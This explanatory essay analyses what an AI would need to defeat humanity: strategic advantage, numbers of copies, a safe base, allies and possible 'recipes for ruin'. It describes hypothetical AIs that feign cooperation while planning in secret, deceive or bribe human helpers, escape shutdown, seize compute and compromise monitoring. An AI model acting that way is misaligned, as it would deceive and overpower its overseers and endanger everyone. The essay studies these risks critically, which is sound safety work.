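# What an AI Would Need to Defeat Humanity: Destructive Knowledge, Strategic Planning and Self-Sustaining Infrastructure

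## What it would mean for an AI to defeat humanity

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over the world against human wishes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists a broader risk, loss of control, among four systemic risks that developers must assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" more literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. To do that, an AI would first need some means of destruction or coercion, the ability to plan and act for long periods without help, and a way to keep its own hardware running.

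### Models, agents, chips and data centres

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large file of numbers plus the code to run it. The numbers, called weights, set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. To set the weights, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then train the model further, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They choose the examples and the rewards but not the rules that the model ends up with,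 so they cannot fully predict how it will behave.

A model produces output only when someone runs it on chips and gives it an input. An agent is a model combined with software that supplies a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser, and that calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. A program that books a train trip, detects a cancellation and rebooks is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is barely one.

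The chips are mostly graphics processing units, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast network links. Most of the later argument depends on two facts. First, a model is a file, so anyone who holds it can copy it and run as many copies as the available chips allow. Second, every copy stops running if the chips lose power.

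### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can block any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

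Under Bostrom's definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one that far outperforms people in nearly every field) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. A singleton may contain countless independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and it may be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom thought the category worth naming because every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Others have narrowed the term. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article for a military readership, introduces the singleton as a future AI that might take over central decision-making for whole societies. Bostrom's wider sense is more useful because it describes a position of power without specifying what happens to everyone else. Altair, Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton*, an entry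 in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, that a singleton might even obliterate civilisation on coming to power.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let its holder create such an order. Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, quoted in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), requires technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". The advantage is relative to the opposition, so an army that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 could not do so today. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, makes a similar comparison and adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

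The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows how hard this notion is to apply in practice. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the United States had a chance to create a singleton in those four years and chose not to take it, and recounts that Americans seriously discussed a first strike on the Soviet Union. But the lead may not have been decisive, because the monopoly helped far more with bombing a country than with governing it afterwards.

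Sotala proposed a weaker notion for such cases, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means ten million or more deaths. An AI that devastated the world and was destroyed in the process would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

### When many AIs count as one agent

Identical weights alone do not make two copies of a model work together. Each copy has its own instructions, inputs and record of what it has done so far. They can play chess against each other, and a company can have one check the other's work for sabotage.

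Bostrom's account of a singleton offers a test for when many AIs count as one agent. Bostrom argued that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and their holders would together amount to one agency, even without a central command. A self-enforcing code could have the same effect if its followers favoured one another enough to give outsiders a reason to join. By that standard, a million copies of a model count as one agent to the extent that they work towards a common result and keep to a common plan while out of contact. AIs from rival companies could also count as one agent, provided each could check whether the others were keeping their side of a bargain.

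In a later article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argued that people could not count on numerous AIs to hold one another in check. AIs copied from one template, or varied only slightly from it, might all have the same flaw in their controls. Unrelated AIs would not necessarily side with people either, just as competition among many humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Bostrom did describe an arrangement that might work, in which AIs with different goals compete for human customers much as companies do, and none is strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition. But that arrangement seems to need a state able to police the AIs. Without one, people would have to look for a strong ally and hope it wins, as small principalities did in seventeenth-century Europe.

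AIs, too, can fail to coordinate. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many escaped AIs each calculate that some rival may be more capable, so they attack early despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Anyone who argues that "the AIs" could win therefore has to explain why they would act together.

### Control, collapse and extinction

People often use the word "doom" for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, explains that some who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of disaster, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two experts who both say 20% may therefore be forecasting different events. *Levels of Doom* points out that this confusion also derails arguments, because a case for extinction tends to fail to persuade listeners who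 expect people to survive but lose power, even where much of the same reasoning would apply to losing power.

Suppose an AI achieves lasting control. Its copies run in data centres on several continents, it reads most official communications, and it commands enough armed force that no government dares to disconnect it. People still work in the mines, power stations and chip factories, and the AI depends on their work. It doesn't need a way to kill everyone, but it must detect resistance, reward and punish people reliably, and keep rival AIs out for decades, because one successful revolt would end its rule.

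Suppose instead that an AI sets off a disaster that kills a large share of the population. Governments dissolve, trade stops, and the survivors live by farming in scattered communities. The AI needs only a single burst of destruction to cause this, and it doesn't have to govern anything afterwards. But its data centres relied on the same power grid and factories as everyone else, so it has probably destroyed itself too. An AI could therefore cause a collapse without defeating humanity.

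Extinction requires more destruction than collapse because everyone must die, even people in the remotest settlements. The AI would need either a means of killing that reaches every person or the ability to keep searching for survivors for years. To outlast its victims, it would also need machines that can generate its power, repair its hardware and eventually make new chips, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. An AI whose aims didn't require its own survival wouldn't need these machines.

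Takeover and extinction can thus occur separately. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs (ones that act against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be around 25%. It argues that even a faint motive to spare people might be enough, because keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could ultimately reach. It puts the chance that AIs would have at least a faint motive at perhaps 85%. A reader replied that 10 to 15% was the most they could honestly give.

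Neither figure rests on data, and the author calls the piece "pretty low-effort notes". The estimate also assumes that AIs already hold all the power and can expand industry without human help, so it doesn't cover how they would reach that point.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 published scenarios for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). It calls events at the maximum of both, such as extinction, "strict" loss of control, and damage that people could still contain with great difficulty "bounded". Scoring the two separately is helpful because a collapse may be terrible and yet allow recovery over generations. But the study leaves out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so the scheme has no clear place for a permanent takeover in which few people die.

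### Defeat and voluntary handover

People might also lose control without a fight. Uuk and colleagues distinguish passive from active loss of control, using terms from an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the AI systems work around or against human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in one definition, which makes sense for a research agenda that has to cover every route to loss of control.

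The two routes should be considered separately because an AI would need different things for each. Sotala's "gradual takeover" illustrates the passive route. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems, which improve until they eventually make all the decisions. People continue because the arrangement is profitable and pleasant. In a milder variant, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong and no manager will risk their job by ignoring it. These AIs need to be useful, but they don't need weapons, secrecy or an independent power supply. The definition of takeover in Redwood Research's notes also excludes power that AIs acquire through trade with people, as long as the AIs largely keep to the deals.

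The boundary between handing over control and being defeated is still blurred, because a handover can make a later defeat easier. An AI that already runs the warehouses and the payroll has less left to seize. People who can take decisions back when they try have only delegated them, so it is reasonable to count a handover as a defeat only if the AI stops such an attempt and can keep stopping them.

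### Whether an AI could win and whether it would try

An AI that could defeat humanity might never attempt it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates capabilities from the "propensity to use" them, and describes two ways a harmful propensity might arise. A person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, or the system might be misaligned because of how developers trained it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This result doesn't imply malice or any other feeling. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for its tendency to act towards a particular outcome.

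Evidence about AI systems' tendencies is often mixed with evidence about their abilities. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including autonomous replication, which is largely an ability, and self-preservation, which is largely a tendency. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It also distinguishes alignment from control, because a misaligned system may remain under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough.

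The subject here is an AI's ability to overpower humanity, which can be studied largely apart from its motive because the practical obstacles are much the same whether the impulse comes from faulty training or a human fanatic's instructions. Motive still matters because it determines which outcome the AI would aim for, and so how much ability it would need. An AI indifferent to its own survival needs the least. Motive also affects when an AI would act. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage suggests that an AI would wait until victory was secure, but Sotala notes that an AI expecting a rival to move first could rationally act even with a slim chance of success. An AI may therefore need much more ability to win than it would need to try.

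## The argument that an AI could win

Writers who believe an AI could defeat humanity mostly rely on one of two arguments. Nick Bostrom's starts from the power that intelligence has given people over other animals, and it concerns a machine far more capable than any person. Holden Karnofsky's requires hundreds of millions of machines, but each need only be about as capable as a skilled remote worker. An objection that refutes one argument may not refute the other.

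### From intelligence to power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to a few abilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Other writers make the same comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Bostrom concludes that if machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, our fate might depend on them as the gorillas' fate depends on us.

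The argument that an AI could win depends on the premise that superior intelligence would bring superior power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which lays out the book's argument as a set of premises, describes the machine as having the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth, including people. Intelligence alone doesn't supply the physical means, so Bostrom has to explain how a machine would get them.

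His explanation is a list of six "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, summarises how each would help an AI take control.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Getting free of human control, winning support, steering what people do |
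| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; getting free of human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-plan any single general, but not all the world's general staffs working together, wouldn't qualify. An AI that met this definition in planning or research would obviously be hard to stop, so the real dispute is over whether any AI would meet it.

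Bostrom thinks one ability can lead to the others. An AI that excelled at AI research, for example, could give itself the social skills it lacked. His takeover scenario begins with researchers making a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. Once the AI does most of the improving, its abilities grow explosively. It then plans in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and later acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Nearly all of this scenario depends on the explosive growth. If each improvement proved harder than the last, the AI would have to attempt the later steps with abilities that people could still match.

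Bostrom also argues that taking over much of the accessible universe requires only a low level of intelligence, which humanity already has. But he is describing a patient, internally coordinated singleton with no opponents, while an AI on Earth would have eight billion human opponents.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He argued that the growth in brain size and complexity that made us human was small compared with the growth before it, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Mice thrive even though an elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than theirs.

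Culture also complicates the comparison. People 20,000 years ago had brains like ours but no writing, farming or metal. One member of the reading group judged their capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with modern technology. Another replied that Stone Age humans had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. A species probably gets most of its power from the knowledge and tools that its intelligence lets it accumulate. A modern AI has a head start on the knowledge because developers train it on much of what people have written, but this training doesn't give it mines, workshops or practised manual skills.

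People build AI systems, test them and control their power supply, whereas apes had no such control over the first humans. Our ancestors also took more than two million years to go from the first stone tools to deciding the fate of gorillas. The comparison with apes makes it plausible that the side with a large enough advantage in ability would eventually win, but it doesn't show how large that advantage must be or how long winning would take.

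### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes does without superpowers. Its argument has six steps:

1. A company develops an AI that can do any intellectual task a person working remotely can do.
2. Training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the company can immediately run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use hardware more efficiently, so their number grows.
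4. They coordinate with one another against people.
5. They secure somewhere to run where people can't shut them down.
6. A population of that size and skill, with a safe base, acquires enough force to defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky asks readers to grant that the AIs coordinate, since the essay is about whether they could win, but he calculates the number of copies. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and each FLOP is one elementary operation, such as an addition. Using a report by Cotra, he assumes that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would use about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could run one copy for roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year.

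That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky calls this "just a starting point", because the copies would go on to earn money and invent things. He thinks their "virtual economy" could end up at least as big as the human one.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky set the computing power needed to run each copy at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, to fit a world in which such AI arrives early, around 2036. With her central estimate and the same amount of training, the answer falls to about 30 million. He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would raise the answer, because training would also take much more computing power. The result is a quantity of work, so the number of copies running at once depends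 on how long training took. A company that trained the AI in three months could run about 1.3 billion copies at once on the same machines, and one that needed two years could run about 160 million.

Readers of the essay found two weak points in its accounting. First, a company might spend 99% of its budget on training and have almost nothing left to run copies. The reply was that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would probably pay as much again once it had worked, and that as computing became more efficient, somebody would soon be able to afford both. Second, if an AI keeps learning on the job, running it might continually incur a large part of the training cost and so no longer be cheap.

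### Counting real copies

Since 2022 several people have tried to count actual AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances, or running copies, of GPT-5 were active at any given time in August 2025, when it was OpenAI's newest model. The estimate appears in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the figure to the population of a small nation but give the comparison little weight, because they doubt that instances will ever be much like individual people. They use the figure to show that once a model exists, it is easy to run many copies.

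*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the number of workers from the amount of work an AI does instead of the number of copies that could run. It estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and divided that by the number of tokens in a person's working day. At the speed of human thought, a day's work comes to about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million digital workers. But on software tasks that people had also done, GPT-5 used far more tokens to do a day's work, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, a method close to Karnofsky's, gives only about 100,000.

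So estimates for one company in one year differ by a factor of 800, depending on how one converts machine output into human labour. They cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

The newest estimates are much higher. Using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers could produce over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion if the agents ran on cheap models. Hardware is also becoming better suited to running agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

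At the upper end, the world could have enough hardware to run Karnofsky's 300 million copies well before 2036. But many companies would own that hardware, whereas he imagined one developer running all the copies. These totals also count agents whether or not they can do everything a remote worker can.

### Whether copies add up

A population of copies may achieve much less than the same number of people. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why this could happen in research. Duplicating a research team may not double its discoveries the way duplicating a factory doubles its output, because both teams may discover the same thing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do the tasks at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell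 points out that no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can begin with the same knowledge and exchange code and experiment logs without years of education, and presumably none of them will leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines take over research, and thinks a technological explosion will probably still follow, though he is uncertain about the timing.

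Trammell's reasoning does more to weaken the claim that AIs would multiply through their own research than the claim that they would be numerous to begin with. Having many copies would help an AI more with persuasion and surveillance than with invention. A million copies can hold a million conversations or watch a million cameras at once with little coordination, but developing a new weapon involves a series of tests that extra copies can't shorten.

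Speed is a separate advantage. In a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by about 2027 there would be hardware for "millions of instances", each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million people, but the copies could also finish a long chain of reasoning sooner than a larger group thinking at human speed. They would still have to wait for the results of any physical experiments their reasoning depended on.

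### Power without bodies

Karnofsky uses a thought experiment to explain how AIs without bodies could be dangerous. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should be worried. Like them, AIs could make money through research and trading, recruit people through deception, threats or promises, and operate machines remotely. He also expects companies and armies to hand AIs control of many vehicles, robots and drones because it would be useful. The AIs would mostly behave themselves until they saw a chance to revolt together.

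The thought experiment helps show how AIs could gain influence, since people already run companies and move large sums of money without leaving their desks. It is a poor guide to whether AIs could keep themselves safe from us. People on another planet would grow their own food and generate their own power out of our reach, while the AIs' servers would sit in our buildings and draw on our grid. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for the AIs. He suggests they could set up an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, either because it officially belonged to human allies or because they had hidden their activity from the company that owned it. Once it had enough weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

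This is the least supported step in the argument. Karnofsky calls his account of it "necessarily speculative" and doesn't want the case to depend on any particular route. The comparison with small countries also leaves out the possibility of a siege. A government afraid to bomb the headquarters could still cut off its electricity and its supply of new chips, which would threaten the AIs unless they could produce both themselves.

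Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence needn't begin with its own industry. It could use human computers, machines and laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needed people. They point out that humans started naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation. They concede, however, that an AI would at first depend on human labour, and researchers at RAND, an American think tank, list the ability to survive without human maintenance among their four requirements for extinction.

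Karnofsky doesn't think keeping the number of AIs small would help, because any AI that escaped could then use idle computing power all over the world. He describes this situation with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In 2026, however, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres to run AI, so an escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers or steal capacity that its owners were using.

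### Small forces and large societies

People who find these arguments too abstract often turn to the history of conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. In 1757 the East India Company, a trading firm, won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 troops against an army of perhaps 50,000. People who cite these cases usually conclude that modest advantages in weapons, organisation and planning can overcome enormous numbers, and that an AI's advantages might be larger.

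All three had a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. After smallpox had ravaged the city, he came back with tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs. Ships kept bringing him men, horses and gunpowder. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. At Plassey, most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne.

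An AI would have no soldiers at first, and its supplies would come from the territory it was trying to conquer. The Aztecs could not close the foundries in Spain, but a government can cut the power to a data centre. The conquistadors were also strangers to the people they attacked, whereas developers can study an AI for months before anyone relies on it.

The analogy holds up best for allies. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and saw themselves as using the Spaniards to win their own war. A government that was losing to a rival might accept an AI's help for much the same reason. Mir Jafar's bargain closely resembles the promises Karnofsky imagines AIs making, and the Company later deposed him. Until it won, though, an AI with human allies would depend on them, and they could change their minds.

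Lists of conquests also tend to omit the failures. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Atahualpa's capture, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and much the same weapons as Pizarro's. He died beside the Mississippi three years later, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico, having conquered nothing. Even the conquest Pizarro began was not complete until 1572, when the last Inca stronghold fell. The Spaniards also wanted the Incas' labour and took over much of the system that organised it, so these cases are evidence about takeover and have little bearing on extinction.

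### Whether rival AIs would balance one another

One objection is that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no single AI could overpower the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about technology, but he argues that it fails if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people, however many companies built the AIs.

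This reply depends on AIs cooperating with one another, which he asked readers to assume at the start. One reader of the essay argued that if AIs pursue their goals to extremes, even a slight difference between two AIs' goals might end their cooperation. Another asked why AIs built for different purposes wouldn't vary in their goals as much as people do. The answer in the discussion was that it isn't clear whether AIs would share many goals or would find one another easier to work with than they would find people, but that both seem reasonably likely if companies develop them all by very similar processes.

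Trammell points out that copies of an AI make a poor research team because they share biases, but their similarity could also make them easier to unite. Bostrom worried about the same similarity in AIs built from one template. Developers who made their agents more varied to get better research might also make a united revolt less likely.

The ownership of chips offers some protection for now. Most AI computing power probably isn't in the hands of the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although their share may become much larger within a few years. If an AI took over all of one company's machines, other people would still own most of the hardware. That helps only if the AIs on the other machines stay loyal or their owners are willing to switch them off. In Karnofsky's most dangerous case, the AIs that people turn to for help have joined the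 revolt.

Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might do little for people. One reader observed that human wars may benefit some animals, but humans keep the power to shape the world. The same reader thought that fierce early competition between AIs might at least give people time to react.

It is unclear whether people would use that time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs of a takeover but doubts that they would be enough, because in revolutions people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The reader replied that a civil war divides people with competing interests, while an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have a strong reason to unite too. People could also monitor the AIs' planning, because the AIs would have to plan on computers that people own, at least until the AIs had compromised the monitoring.

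## Recipes for ruin: whether they exist and whether an AI could find them

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs win through numbers, skill and allies, all of which take time to build up. A recipe for ruin, meaning a cheap and easily followed way to end humanity or kill more than 90% of people, would be a shortcut. The term and the threshold come from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who writes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that nobody yet knows of such a recipe.

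### Questioning an oracle

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) asks readers to set AI aside and imagine an oracle that knows everything. Someone could ask it whether a bright teenager with $10,000, a spare month and simple instructions could build, without arousing suspicion, a device that would destroy the world, or how little such a device could cost. They could also ask whether some arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons, or even some state of a single electron, would destroy the world if anyone created it. When Nielsen asked on Twitter what one electron with an absurdly high energy would do to the Earth, the physicists who replied disagreed.

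The oracle's answers would be facts about physics and existing technology, and would be the same even if nobody ever built a powerful AI. Arguments about superintelligence often stall because one side says the machine would have godlike powers and the other replies that no machine could have them. With the oracle, people can first discuss whether recipes for ruin exist, and only then whether an AI could find them.

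Nielsen asked many people such questions and was surprised by how much their intuitions differed. Some couldn't conceive of a recipe for ruin. Quite a few imaginative scientists with a long view of technology found it plausible, because they knew how unlikely many properties of matter would have seemed before anyone discovered them. Their intuition deserves some weight, but science has also shown that many things people once imagined, such as perpetual motion, are impossible.

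### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

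His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

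Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction. Bostrom distinguishes four ways of reaching it.

| Type of vulnerability | What makes devastation likely |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people set off the disaster by accident |
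| Type 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so |
| Type 2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation |

A recipe for ruin is an extreme case of a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom notes that the more damage a single incident does, the harder it can be to cause and still count as Type 1. A technology that kills a few thousand people at a time qualifies only if many people can use it, while one that kills billions at once may qualify even if it takes a small team a year of work.

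The vulnerable world hypothesis and the claim that a recipe for ruin exists could each be true without the other, although Nielsen at one point treats them as the same. A world with no recipe for ruin could still be vulnerable to an accident, an arms race or accumulated small harms. A recipe that nobody ever found would not make the hypothesis true, because the hypothesis is about capabilities that civilisation will attain. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) expects that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people explore.

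Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that would make its end nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat this as obvious and refuse to discuss it. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. For example, a fire that would level a wooden town does much less harm in a city with fire-resistant walls, alarms and a fire brigade.

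### Ice-9 and the argument from chance

Nielsen uses Ice-9, an imaginary form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to answer the objection that wrecking a planet takes more energy than a handful of particles could supply. Ice-9 stays solid at room temperature, and a crystal of it turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so one crystal that reaches the sea freezes every ocean. The crystal supplies almost no energy, but it starts a rearrangement that the water continues by itself.

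A better objection is that if Ice-9 were possible, the oceans would already be solid. Their molecules have been colliding and forming new configurations for billions of years, so if any configuration could seed Ice-9, the argument goes, it would have formed by now.

Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that Ice-9 is very unlikely to arise by chance in the next thousand years. But it is weak evidence about whether someone could design Ice-9, because the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

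Suppose, for illustration, that a seed crystal needs 100 parts in the right arrangement and that each part could take any of ten forms, giving 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If every molecule had taken part in a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, about 10⁷⁶ arrangements would have occurred, or one in every 10²⁴ of those possible. The seed would almost certainly never have formed.

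A designer who understood water wouldn't have to search at random. If they could work out one part at a time, they would find the same seed in at most 1,000 tries. But real problems can seldom be divided this way, and if every part affected all the others, the designer might do little better than random trials in the sea. So the argument from chance is strong against simple recipes that would often have occurred in nature, but weak against recipes that are complicated or need conditions that have never occurred on Earth.

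None of this is evidence that Ice-9 or anything like it is possible. Nielsen gives a more realistic example, an invented planet whose sand is a flammable metal. The air smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Yet a hot enough spark would light the sand. The heat would break down the air and release oxygen, feeding a fire that could spread across the planet. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, any of them could start it. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of whether this would work.

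The same spark would do nothing remarkable on an ordinary beach. Nielsen originally thought that the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin existed. He now thinks that accidents of history, such as what the ground is made of, also matter. Whether such recipes exist can therefore change. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when someone discovers a danger and closing when protection becomes affordable, though some never close.

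### From a recipe to a catastrophe

Nielsen lists four hopes about recipes for ruin, all of which he strongly doubts: that none exist, that superintelligent AIs couldn't develop them, that safeguards would stop the AIs from passing them on to people, and that nobody who learned one would be both willing and able to use it.

His list assumes that a person does the damage. If the AI itself is the attacker, safeguards on what it tells people are of little help, and the remaining questions are whether a recipe exists, whether the AI could discover it, whether anyone could carry it out, and whether anyone would. Catastrophe requires a yes to all four. If each yes had even odds, given a yes to the questions before it, the overall chance would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. That figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but the example shows that a person can take each step seriously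 and still think catastrophe unlikely.

A recipe for ruin is by definition easy enough for a bright teenager to follow, but an AI without a body would have to hire or deceive somebody, or control a suitable robot, to get the materials and carry out the steps. An AI with plenty of money and many helpers could also use a procedure that now takes the resources of a large country, so a powerful AI may have more ways to cause ruin than there are recipes in Nielsen's sense. Any of them would still have to reach nearly everyone, and causing extinction would mean reaching every person, which is the central difficulty in RAND's study of extinction.

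Whether anyone would use a recipe depends largely on how many people could. Suppose one person in a million would, and each decides independently. If 1,000 people have the recipe, the chance that at least one is willing is about 0.1%. If ten million have it, an average of ten would be willing, and the chance that none is willing falls to about one in 22,000. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that someone would use a sufficiently easy means of destruction.

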